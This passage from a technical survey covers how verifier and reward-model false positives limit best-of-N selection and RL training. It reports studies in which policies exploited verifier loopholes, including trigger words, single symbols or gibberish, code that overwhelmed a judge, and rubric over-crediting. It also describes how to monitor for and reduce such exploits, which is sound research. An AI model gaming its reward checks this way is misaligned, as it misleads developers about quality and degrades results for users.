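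The second half of that result holds only if there are no false positives at all. Rewriting the ceiling shows why:

$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{t}}$$

For a given question, the ceiling depends only on the ratio *f*/*t*, so halving the TPR lowers it as much as doubling the FPR. In the example, either change lowers it from 43% to 27%. Making a scorer stricter raises the ceiling only if the FPR falls by a larger factor than the TPR.

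An analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues implies that the ceiling exceeds the generator's solve rate by *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*, or 23 points in the example. Selection gains nothing if the scorer accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and it makes results worse if the scorer accepts wrong answers more often.

Real reward models can come close to this on hard problems. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) took stored answers from Llama-3.1-8B and kept only problems the model solved less than 30% of the time. Bae set each reward model's threshold to accept 5% of wrong answers, then drew an average of two answers per problem, moving on once the reward model accepted one. The table compares the precision predicted by the formula with the share of accepted answers that were right.

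| Problems | Reward model | TPR | Precision, calculated | Precision, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, average *p* = 0.13 | Qwen PRM | 54% | 62% | 64% |
| MATH-500, average *p* = 0.13 | InternLM2 Reward 7B | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| GPQA, average *p* = 0.12 | ArmorRM | 5% | 12% | 11% |
| GPQA, average *p* = 0.12 | Qwen PRM | 3% | 8% | 9% |

On GPQA, these two reward models had an FPR of only 5%, but their TPR was no higher, so the answers they accepted were no more likely to be correct than answers chosen at random.

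Bae also tested the asymmetry between the two errors when many problems share one budget of attempts. The baseline gave attempts to each unsolved problem in turn, while a second policy used a related model's past results to concentrate on problems that looked solvable. With a perfect verifier and an average of 16 attempts per problem, the second policy solved 3 to 12 percentage points more than the baseline on four hard sets. This gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but fell to at most 0.6 points when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. At that rate, a problem the model can never solve has a 56% chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts, after which it gets no more attempts.

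### Questions of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one question. Putting a benchmark's average rates into it can give a result that is too high or too low.

Suppose the generator solves half the questions 39% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, so that *p* still averages 0.2. With the same scorer, the ceilings are 66% and 3%, which average 34% instead of 43%. A test with one candidate per question wouldn't reveal the difference, because success is 18% either way.

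Problems in real benchmarks vary this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured solve rates give 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Differences in the false positive rate between questions have the opposite effect. Suppose the scorer rejects every wrong answer to 70% of the questions and accepts every wrong answer to the rest. Its average FPR is still 30%, but with *p* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.9 the ceiling rises to 76%, because the scorer accepts only right answers to most questions. Iyengar found a similar pattern on the programming benchmark CodeContests, where the public tests accept no wrong programs for most tasks but accept many for a few tasks. A developer should therefore apply the formula to each question separately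 and average the results.

### Taking the highest score

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that best-of-N does worse on harder questions because the generator produces fewer correct candidates and the reward model is less able to tell them from wrong ones.

To calculate the success rate, divide the scores into bins. Let *R*ᵦ be the share of candidates in bin *b* or lower, and *q*ᵦ the share of candidates in bin *b* that are right. The highest score among N candidates falls in bin *b* with probability *R*ᵦᴺ − *R*ᵦ₋₁ᴺ, so

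$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_b \big(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\big)\,q_b$$

The next table compares two invented scorers, A and B, that differ only near the top. Both scored the same 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are right.

| Score | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 580 | 20 | 580 |
| Middle | 60 | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| High | 118 | 32 | 112 | 38 |
| Top | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

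With a threshold of "high" or above, both scorers have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, but their best-of-N results are very different. The last column is for a selector that picks at random among candidates scored "high" or above, which works equally well with either scorer.

| Candidates | Best-of-N with A | Best-of-N with B | Accept "high" or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 38% |
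| 16 | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 51% | 77% | 75% |
| 256 | 24% | 80% | 75% |

With scorer A, accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. The top bin holds only 1% of candidates, so it hardly matters with four draws. The chance that at least one candidate falls in that bin is 47% with 64 draws and 92% with 256. Accuracy therefore approaches the top bin's precision of 20%, which is no better than picking at random.

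Raising the threshold wouldn't help scorer A either. If the selector accepted only the top bin, its FPR would fall from 5% to 1%, but its TPR would fall from 60% to 1% and its precision from 75% to 20%.

An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. Only 1% of A's wrong answers reach the top bin, so more than a third of the time, a sample of 100 wrong answers would include none from that bin. To predict what happens at N = 256, a tester needs labels for roughly the highest-scoring 1 in 256 candidates. Scoring a large pool first and labeling only the top requires fewer labels than labeling candidates at random.

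Testing with small N doesn't solve this, because A and B are equally accurate with four candidates and 56 points apart with 256. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) study selection by a threshold that gets stricter as the budget grows. They prove that the accuracies observed up to any given budget are consistent with both a scorer that eventually reaches 100% and one that falls to zero. Ruling out scorers whose precision falls as the threshold rises narrows the range only to between no further gain and perfect accuracy.

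Dorner and colleagues express the limit through the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. If *m* is the slope of the curve where both rates approach zero, then best-of-N and the ever stricter threshold both approach

$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-p)}$$

For scorer A, the slope at the strictest threshold is 1, since the top bin holds 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Scorer B's top bin holds 4% of right answers and 0.25% of wrong ones, so its slope is 16 and its limit is 80%. In experiments with a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, Dorner and colleagues found verifiers that performed similarly with few samples but differently with more.

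### Whether high scores go wrong in practice

How accuracy changes with N depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. In the earlier bell-curve example, right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones, with the same spread. The FPR at the threshold was 24%, so with *p* = 0.2 an accept/reject selector could not exceed 49% accuracy. Best-of-N with the same scorer approaches 100% as N grows, because the ratio of right to wrong answers keeps rising with the score. A scorer with a mediocre FPR can therefore still be a good best-of-N selector.

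If wrong answers have the wider spread of scores, they eventually dominate the top even though right answers score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one. With means μ and standard deviations σ for right (*c*) and wrong (*w*) answers,

$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

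If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, *n*\* is about 7 when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. The estimate ignores how many of the candidates are right and doesn't give the exact N with the highest accuracy. Small errors in the measured spread would also change it enough to make it useless for choosing N.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) considers scores made of a candidate's true quality plus random error. With bell-curve errors, the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate keeps improving as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, it levels off. With still heavier tails, it falls back to the accuracy of a random candidate, because the highest score then reflects almost entirely an extreme error. In the Laplace case, if right answers score two units higher on average and the errors have a scale of one unit, the ratio of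 right to wrong answers among the top scores is e² ≈ 7.4 times the overall ratio. If 20% of candidates are right (*p* = 0.2), accuracy levels off at 65%.

*Whether or Where?* examined real pools of candidates from several subjects, generators and reward models, and found that such failures at the top were rare and occurred only in code generation. So the decline is possible, but a developer shouldn't assume it will happen. Best-of-N can also beat a fixed threshold. In Iyengar's test on software issues, with 16 attempts per issue, choosing the highest score solved 4.4 percentage points more of the issues than the best of three thresholds did.

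*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) suggests one reason why code might be vulnerable. Outcome reward models gave high scores to programs that looked right but contained a small error, such as the wrong division operator or a loop that changed the list it was reading. These programs ranked about 31 places too high on average. Such a program shares almost all its text with a correct one, so it can score about as high, even though one wrong character is enough to make it fail.

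### Judges that make the same mistakes

As with panels of judges that label test data, a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share.

Iyengar tested this on stored verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, one call accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the right ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers and 95.5% of the right ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, each at the average rate, about 15% would have.

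Voting can raise the FPR because a majority of many calls accepts almost every answer that a randomly chosen judge would accept with probability above one half, and almost none with probability below it. The selector therefore nearly always accepts a wrong answer that 75% of calls accept. If judges always agree about an answer, voting changes nothing.

A higher FPR isn't enough to make voting harmful, since voting usually raises the TPR as well. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates. With *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ as the FPR and TPR of a majority of *k* calls, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

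$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Iyengar gives an example of each case, both with *p* = 0.4. In both examples, 60% of wrong answers each pass 75% of calls and the other 40% each pass only 5%, so unlimited voting raises the FPR from 47% to 60%. In the first example, every call accepts the same 90% of right answers, so voting leaves the TPR at 90% and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, each right answer passes 60% of calls, so voting raises the TPR from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the higher FPR.

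On MATH-500, voting over nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right answers by 1.026, which meets the condition for harm. The harm was tiny, however. If half the candidates were right, those rates would lower the ceiling from 64.7% to 64.1%. Calculated separately for each problem, the ceiling fell for 61% of problems, but its average fell only from 0.718 to 0.717. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the main loss was the computation spent on eight extra calls per candidate.

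On GPQA, the same procedure multiplied the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 0.75 and for right answers by 1.07. It raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Iyengar's statistical fit suggests that the judges' verdicts on wrong answers were much closer to independent on GPQA than on MATH-500.

With error rates averaged over all GPQA questions, the formula would have exaggerated this benefit, predicting a gain of 10.0 points at 64 candidates, about twice the real one. The judges were more lenient on easier questions, and averaging hides that. With each question's own rates, taken from a labelled sample of other questions, the formula predicted 4.6 points. A developer can run the same check before paying for more judges by collecting several verdicts on labelled answers and comparing the two ratios.

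### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far, a wrong submission and no submission have counted as equally bad, but a subtle bug in released software may do far more damage than an unsolved task. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c*, and submitting nothing is worth 0. Submitting an accepted answer is then worthwhile on average only if the precision exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% for *c* = 1, 80% for *c* = 4, and 91% for *c* = 10. The selector in the first example, with a precision of 43%, is worth using only if *c* is below 0.75.

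Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts is often small but above zero, because questions differ in difficulty. They sampled solutions to HumanEval tasks until one passed the original unit tests. Easy tasks usually ended with a correct solution in the first few attempts. The remaining tasks were mostly hard, and a solution that passed on those was more likely to be wrong. If every question were alike, precision would be the same at every attempt, and it would be best to make either no attempts or as many as possible.

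The table below uses their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the other 42% with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The last column is the second divided by the third, and gives the highest cost at which the attempt is still worth making.

| Attempt | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Worth making if *c* is below |
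|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

When a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, even the first attempt has a negative expected value, 0.559 − 10 × 0.110 = −0.54. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts this way for many generators, and at that ratio it was zero for almost all of them.

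That result comes from the simplified model fitted to HumanEval data. The direct measurements only considered cases where the harm from a wrong program was up to eight times the benefit of a correct one. At four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models shown. All of these generators date from 2024 or earlier, and the best number of attempts may not be zero for newer ones. If a generator solved 95% of such tasks and the tests accepted half of its wrong programs, 97% of the accepted programs would be correct, well above the 91% needed. On tasks that the same generator seldom solved, it might again be best to submit nothing.

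### Where the calculations fail

The formulas assume that the candidates for a question are independent. This is true if the generator draws each one separately from the same prompt, even if many of the answers are identical, but not if it revises earlier attempts or extends several candidates from a shared beginning. Suppose a search grows 16 solutions from four partial ones, four from each, and solutions with the same beginning are all right or all wrong and get the same verdict. In the first example, the 16 candidates would then be equivalent to four independent ones, and the success rate would be 38% instead of 43%. The formulas also don't cover a judge that compares all the candidates side by side, because its verdict on one depends on the others.

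The rates are also hard to estimate. Iyengar fitted the accept/reject formula to 32 samples per task and used it to predict success with up to 8,192. With a simulated verifier designed to satisfy the formula's assumptions, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power-law curve that extended the early trend. With the real public tests of CodeContests, the formula's advantage over the power law shrank to about 0.6 points across several sample sizes.

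For best-of-N on software issues, the power law was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with the formula's 3.3. The formula's prediction depended heavily on the few highest scores. With 16 attempts, it was 2.4 points too high when Iyengar used the observed spread of scores and 7.4 points too low when Iyengar used a bell curve instead. These calculations are therefore more reliable for determining whether a ceiling exists and what sets it than for predicting accuracy far beyond the tested N.

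They also hold the generator fixed, so a new generator, or a policy that is still in training, needs a new calculation.

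## Checking the scorer while a model is trained against it

In reinforcement learning, every accepted response makes similar ones more likely in the next batch, so a rare false positive can become the policy's usual output. A false positive rate measured before training can be out of date within a few dozen steps. In best-of-N sampling, the generator doesn't change, so the scorer wrongly accepts the same share of responses however many are drawn.

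### One accepted error in a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives each response an advantage, which measures how its reward *r* compares with the rewards in its group:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r̄* and *σᵣ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes similar responses more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and the verifier accepts one of them because it contains an odd phrase. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven each have −0.38. The policy learns to write more answers like the accepted one, including ones with the odd phrase.

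Right answers in the same group don't correct a false positive. If the verifier accepts three right answers and one wrong one, all four get an advantage of +1.

Suppose the phrase has spread to seven of the eight responses, and the eighth is an honest attempt. If the attempt is wrong, the verifier rejects it and its advantage is −2.65. If it is right, the verifier accepts all eight and every advantage is zero. The honest attempt never gets a positive advantage, so training does not push the policy back toward honest attempts.

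The growth also compounds. If each training step multiplied the odds of the phrase by 1.1, its share of responses would go from 1% to 50% in 48 steps.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when wrong responses make up a growing share of the accepted ones. Call that share *q*. Let *h*, *g* and *n* be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make accepted errors, right answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. For an idealised training process with exact gradients and a verifier that accepts every right answer, *q* grows exactly when

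$$(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with *q*, so accepted errors contribute to their own growth. The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also moves the policy towards accepted errors. If the first term is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved when *q* started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

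In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the first systematic curves showing reward diverging from quality. As optimisation pushed a reward model's score up, true quality rose at first and then fell. The reward models gave continuous scores, and the main variable was the amount of optimisation. In later experiments with accept-or-reject verifiers, the outcome depended heavily on which errors the verifier made. Some errors only delayed learning, while others stopped it early or ruined the policy.

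### Which errors a policy can exploit

If a verifier's errors are random, the policy can't learn to exploit them. The same wrong answer may be rewarded one time and not the next, so nothing in it predicts whether it will be rewarded. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by Youden's index. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction as long as the index is positive.

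Policies can tolerate a lot of reward noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A false positive is exploitable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it and the scorer rewards it reliably. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) assesses the risk by the number of rewarded responses a loophole yields per training step. If a step has 256 responses, one response in a thousand contains the trigger, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the loophole yields 0.23 rewarded responses per step. In the paper, a policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge with about 300 rewarded responses in total. The researchers decided not to train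 against another judge because its loopholes would yield fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per step, or about 50 over 300 steps.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such loopholes under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The verifier had the correct answers, and they added one kind of error to it at a time. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 21% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16%.

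| Wrong answers the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had very different effects because they led the policy to answer in different ways. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then stated an arbitrary number. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" still solved 90% of the problems, almost as many as the one trained with an accurate verifier, so it had lost reliability more than ability. The model trained on "python" solved 4%.

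To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, calculated from true correctness, of the outputs that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$$

*Sₜ* is the set of outputs with trigger *t*. A negative value means these outputs are worse than average. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B dozens of times, rewarding a different three-word phrase each time. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

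| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. With "let me verify", it learned to solve the problems and stopped using the phrase. Both positive phrases appear in normal solutions, so the policy kept them, and accuracy levelled off because nearly every output already earned full reward.

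Surprisingly, the policy did not learn to exploit "let me verify". The phrase appeared in 5.9% of 256 responses at the start, so it earned about 15 rewards per step, far more than the 0.17 that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* treats as safe. Frequent reward is therefore not enough for exploitation. The policy may have learned arithmetic so quickly that the phrase soon brought little extra reward. All the phrases in this test appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so the test reveals little about very rare triggers.

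The effect also depended on how often the false reward was given. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was almost normal. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse, recovered after about step 100 and ended below normal accuracy. A likely reason is that a trick rewarded half the time earns less on average than trying to solve the problem, once the policy is right more than half the time. Qwen was close to that point from the start, since it already solved 53% of the problems with less random sampling.

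A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as it did when the model was trained with an accurate verifier.

The initial false positive rate (FPR) poorly predicted how much damage the verifier would do. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on either both sides of the right answer or only one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, perhaps because it trained the policy to miss consistently in one direction. The main results held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all come from one arithmetic task with artificial triggers.

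### Policies that found a loophole by themselves

Real verifiers have loopholes that nobody planted. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how a policy found the opening-brace loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker judged each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers it rejected. Fine-tuning this model on about 20,000 examples raised its precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62.

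The better verifier was easier to exploit. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades until about iteration 450, then surged because the policy had begun to submit single symbols and long strings of gibberish that the verifier accepted. The policy's accuracy fell and training collapsed. This didn't happen with the original model or with the rule-based checker alone.

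If each iteration used the full batch of 1,024 questions with eight responses each, the policy had submitted about 3.7 million responses before the surge. A test set of a few thousand ordinary answers is unlikely to contain a trigger that took that many responses to find.

These results call for caution because Huang and colleagues seem to have trained only once with each verifier, and the fine-tuned verifier's prompt also included the question. Fixed attacks also didn't fully predict the exploit. After fine-tuning, the verifier accepted 35% of replies that merely claimed to be correct or used similar openers, up from 22%. It accepted 11% of gibberish, down from 21%, but the policy still used gibberish.

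A table of best results would not show the collapse. The best checkpoint from the collapsed run averaged 58.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the run with the original verifier and 55.1% for the run with the rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one.

Testing a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can rule out a bad judge, though passing doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

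Whether a policy finds a loophole can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH ten times with different random seeds, against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps and made up 88% of the false positives. If half of all runs collapse, a developer who trains once has an even chance of seeing no problem, and one who trains twice still has a one-in-four chance of missing it. The policy that learned to write only "Thought Process:" collapsed in a similar way, but onto an opening phrase.

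An agent can exploit a judge through its actions as well as its answers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes training runs on search tasks in which the agent should make only one change to its environment. The agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to accept wrong results. *Gaia2* does not say how often the judge did this, but reports that adding a general check of the output's style stopped the exploit.

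### Judges that grade against a rubric

A policy can also benefit from a judge's errors without finding a single trick. For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses for comparison but never supplied rewards.

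Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They counted one of these judgments as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Wrong credits before training, share of all verdicts | Wrong share of newly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
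| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The third column must show false positives as a share of all verdicts, because its figures add up to 100% with the false negatives and the agreements. Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but the standard rate is higher because it divides by the unmet criteria only. If 70% of the criteria were unmet, the standard rate would be about 15% in medicine and 28% in science for GPT-4o-mini, and 7% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

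The last column is a false discovery rate for new credits. It could rise even if the judge's FPR stayed the same, because a policy eventually runs out of new criteria it can really satisfy, and most of the credits it can still gain are then wrong. Other results confirm that training against the weak judge did harm. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

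Of the wrong credits, 36% went to responses that met only part of a criterion with several parts, 35% to responses that left the credited point unstated, and 29% to responses that were on topic but didn't make the required claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge. The responses became much longer and made more claims, which gives a lenient judge more to match with its criteria.

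A stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

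### Why leaky unit tests did little harm

Some systematic false positives don't spoil training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In one arm, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105 tests per task. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps.

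The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but its accuracy on 292 held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Both early and late in training, about 15% of the programs rewarded in that arm failed the larger test set. Close to half of those really were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or unclear requirements.

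No single trick exploits the loopholes in all of these tests. A program that passes the weak tests for one task earns no reward on the next, and even within one large group of 55 wrong programs, no two were the same. By contrast, an opening brace can fool a learned verifier on every question, so rewards from thousands of different prompts all push the policy toward using it.

The errors also predated training, which rewarded mistakes the model was already making. Zhang sampled programs from untrained models, kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found the same characteristic errors. In most groups with a wrong program that passed, a correct program also passed and earned the same reward, so the wrong one had no advantage over it.

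Training put some pressure on the model towards wrong code, because in 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. False positives still didn't measurably increase in 400 steps, or in 800-step runs with two other small models, though one of those longer tests was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

The result is only partly reassuring. Both arms gained less than 3 points on held-out tasks, so there wasn't much improvement to lose, and a loss of 0.75 points would have been about a third of it. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable policy might learn to recognise what weak tests usually leave out, and that trigger would work across tasks.

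### What to measure during training

Reward can't show whether a policy is improving or exploiting its verifier, so developers should track true accuracy beside it. The gap between the two depends on both kinds of error. If *s* is the share of responses that are right, then

$$\text{reward} - \text{accuracy} = (1-s)\cdot\text{FPR} - s\cdot\text{FNR}$$

A sudden widening of the gap between reward and accuracy is a strong warning, as it was for Huang and colleagues at iteration 450. But an inaccurate verifier can still produce a gap of zero. If half the responses are right, and the verifier rejects 20% of the right ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the errors cancel and reward equals accuracy.

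Developers should measure the scorer's false positive rate on the model's current outputs. For a quick check for false positives, they need to label only accepted responses. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong response about 95% of the time.

These checks have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, the FPR of the verifier that accepted near misses rose to almost 100% by about step 50. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and policies learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 steps. Checking every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, would leave time to react in most of these cases.

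The labels used to check the verifier must come from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters can't in general reveal whether accepted responses are wrong. If two possible standards of correctness agree on everything the verifier rejects but disagree on what it accepts, training produces the same record under both, so a monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often whether or not there are errors.

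A stronger LLM judge can supply these outside labels, but it may also give the policy's outputs inflated scores. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning judges whose outputs also got inflated scores from the separate judge meant to measure true quality. Those policies reached a win rate of almost 90% on a creative-writing benchmark. People should therefore read some of the accepted outputs, especially when responses suddenly become shorter, longer or more alike. Another easy check is to reword outputs and score them again, which removed 43% of a policy's gain in reward in one earlier experiment.

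Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together as the policy learns to follow it. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked.

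This doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, which concerns guarantees that hold for any standard of correctness. The measure works only if the policy's attempts to follow the rubric are better responses. That was true in these runs but might not be elsewhere, so the measure is best used to decide when to collect independent labels.

Those labels can also change the course of training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with the accurate one at regular intervals. When they used the accurate verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

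Moya and colleagues audited individual responses instead. They trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that makes audited errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% were correct. The audits were always right, and the errors were all of one simple kind. If auditors make mistakes or overlook a type of error, the correction will be weaker.

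## Lowering the false positive rate

Audits like those of Moya and colleagues correct a policy's responses one at a time. A developer can also change the scorer, or the rule that turns its scores into choices. Changing the threshold takes the least work, because it requires only some labelled outputs. Retraining the scorer takes more, and adding a check that doesn't rely on a learned scorer often takes the most. Most remedies also make the scorer reject more correct answers, which matters because the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate limits how much repeated sampling can help.

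### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the developer scores labelled wrong outputs from the current generator and picks a cutoff that only the permitted share of them exceeds. For a target false positive rate of 5%, 10 of 200 wrong outputs would score above the cutoff. Labelled outputs from the previous generator aren't enough, since reward models often give a stronger generator's answers higher scores whether they are right or wrong.

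A developer needs many labelled wrong outputs to show that the FPR is low. Even if the threshold is above the score of every one, the developer needs about 300 independent wrong outputs to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%.

Bae tested how closely reward models keep to a target FPR on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time. Bae set each reward model's threshold on half of the problems so that it accepted 1% or 5% of the wrong answers, then measured its FPR on all the problems. The FPR was 1.0% to 1.2% for the 1% target and 5.0% for the 5% target. Rates on new problems alone may be slightly higher, because these figures include the problems used to set the thresholds. If a reward model with an overall rate of 1.2% accepted exactly 1.0% on that half, it accepted about 1.4% on the other half.

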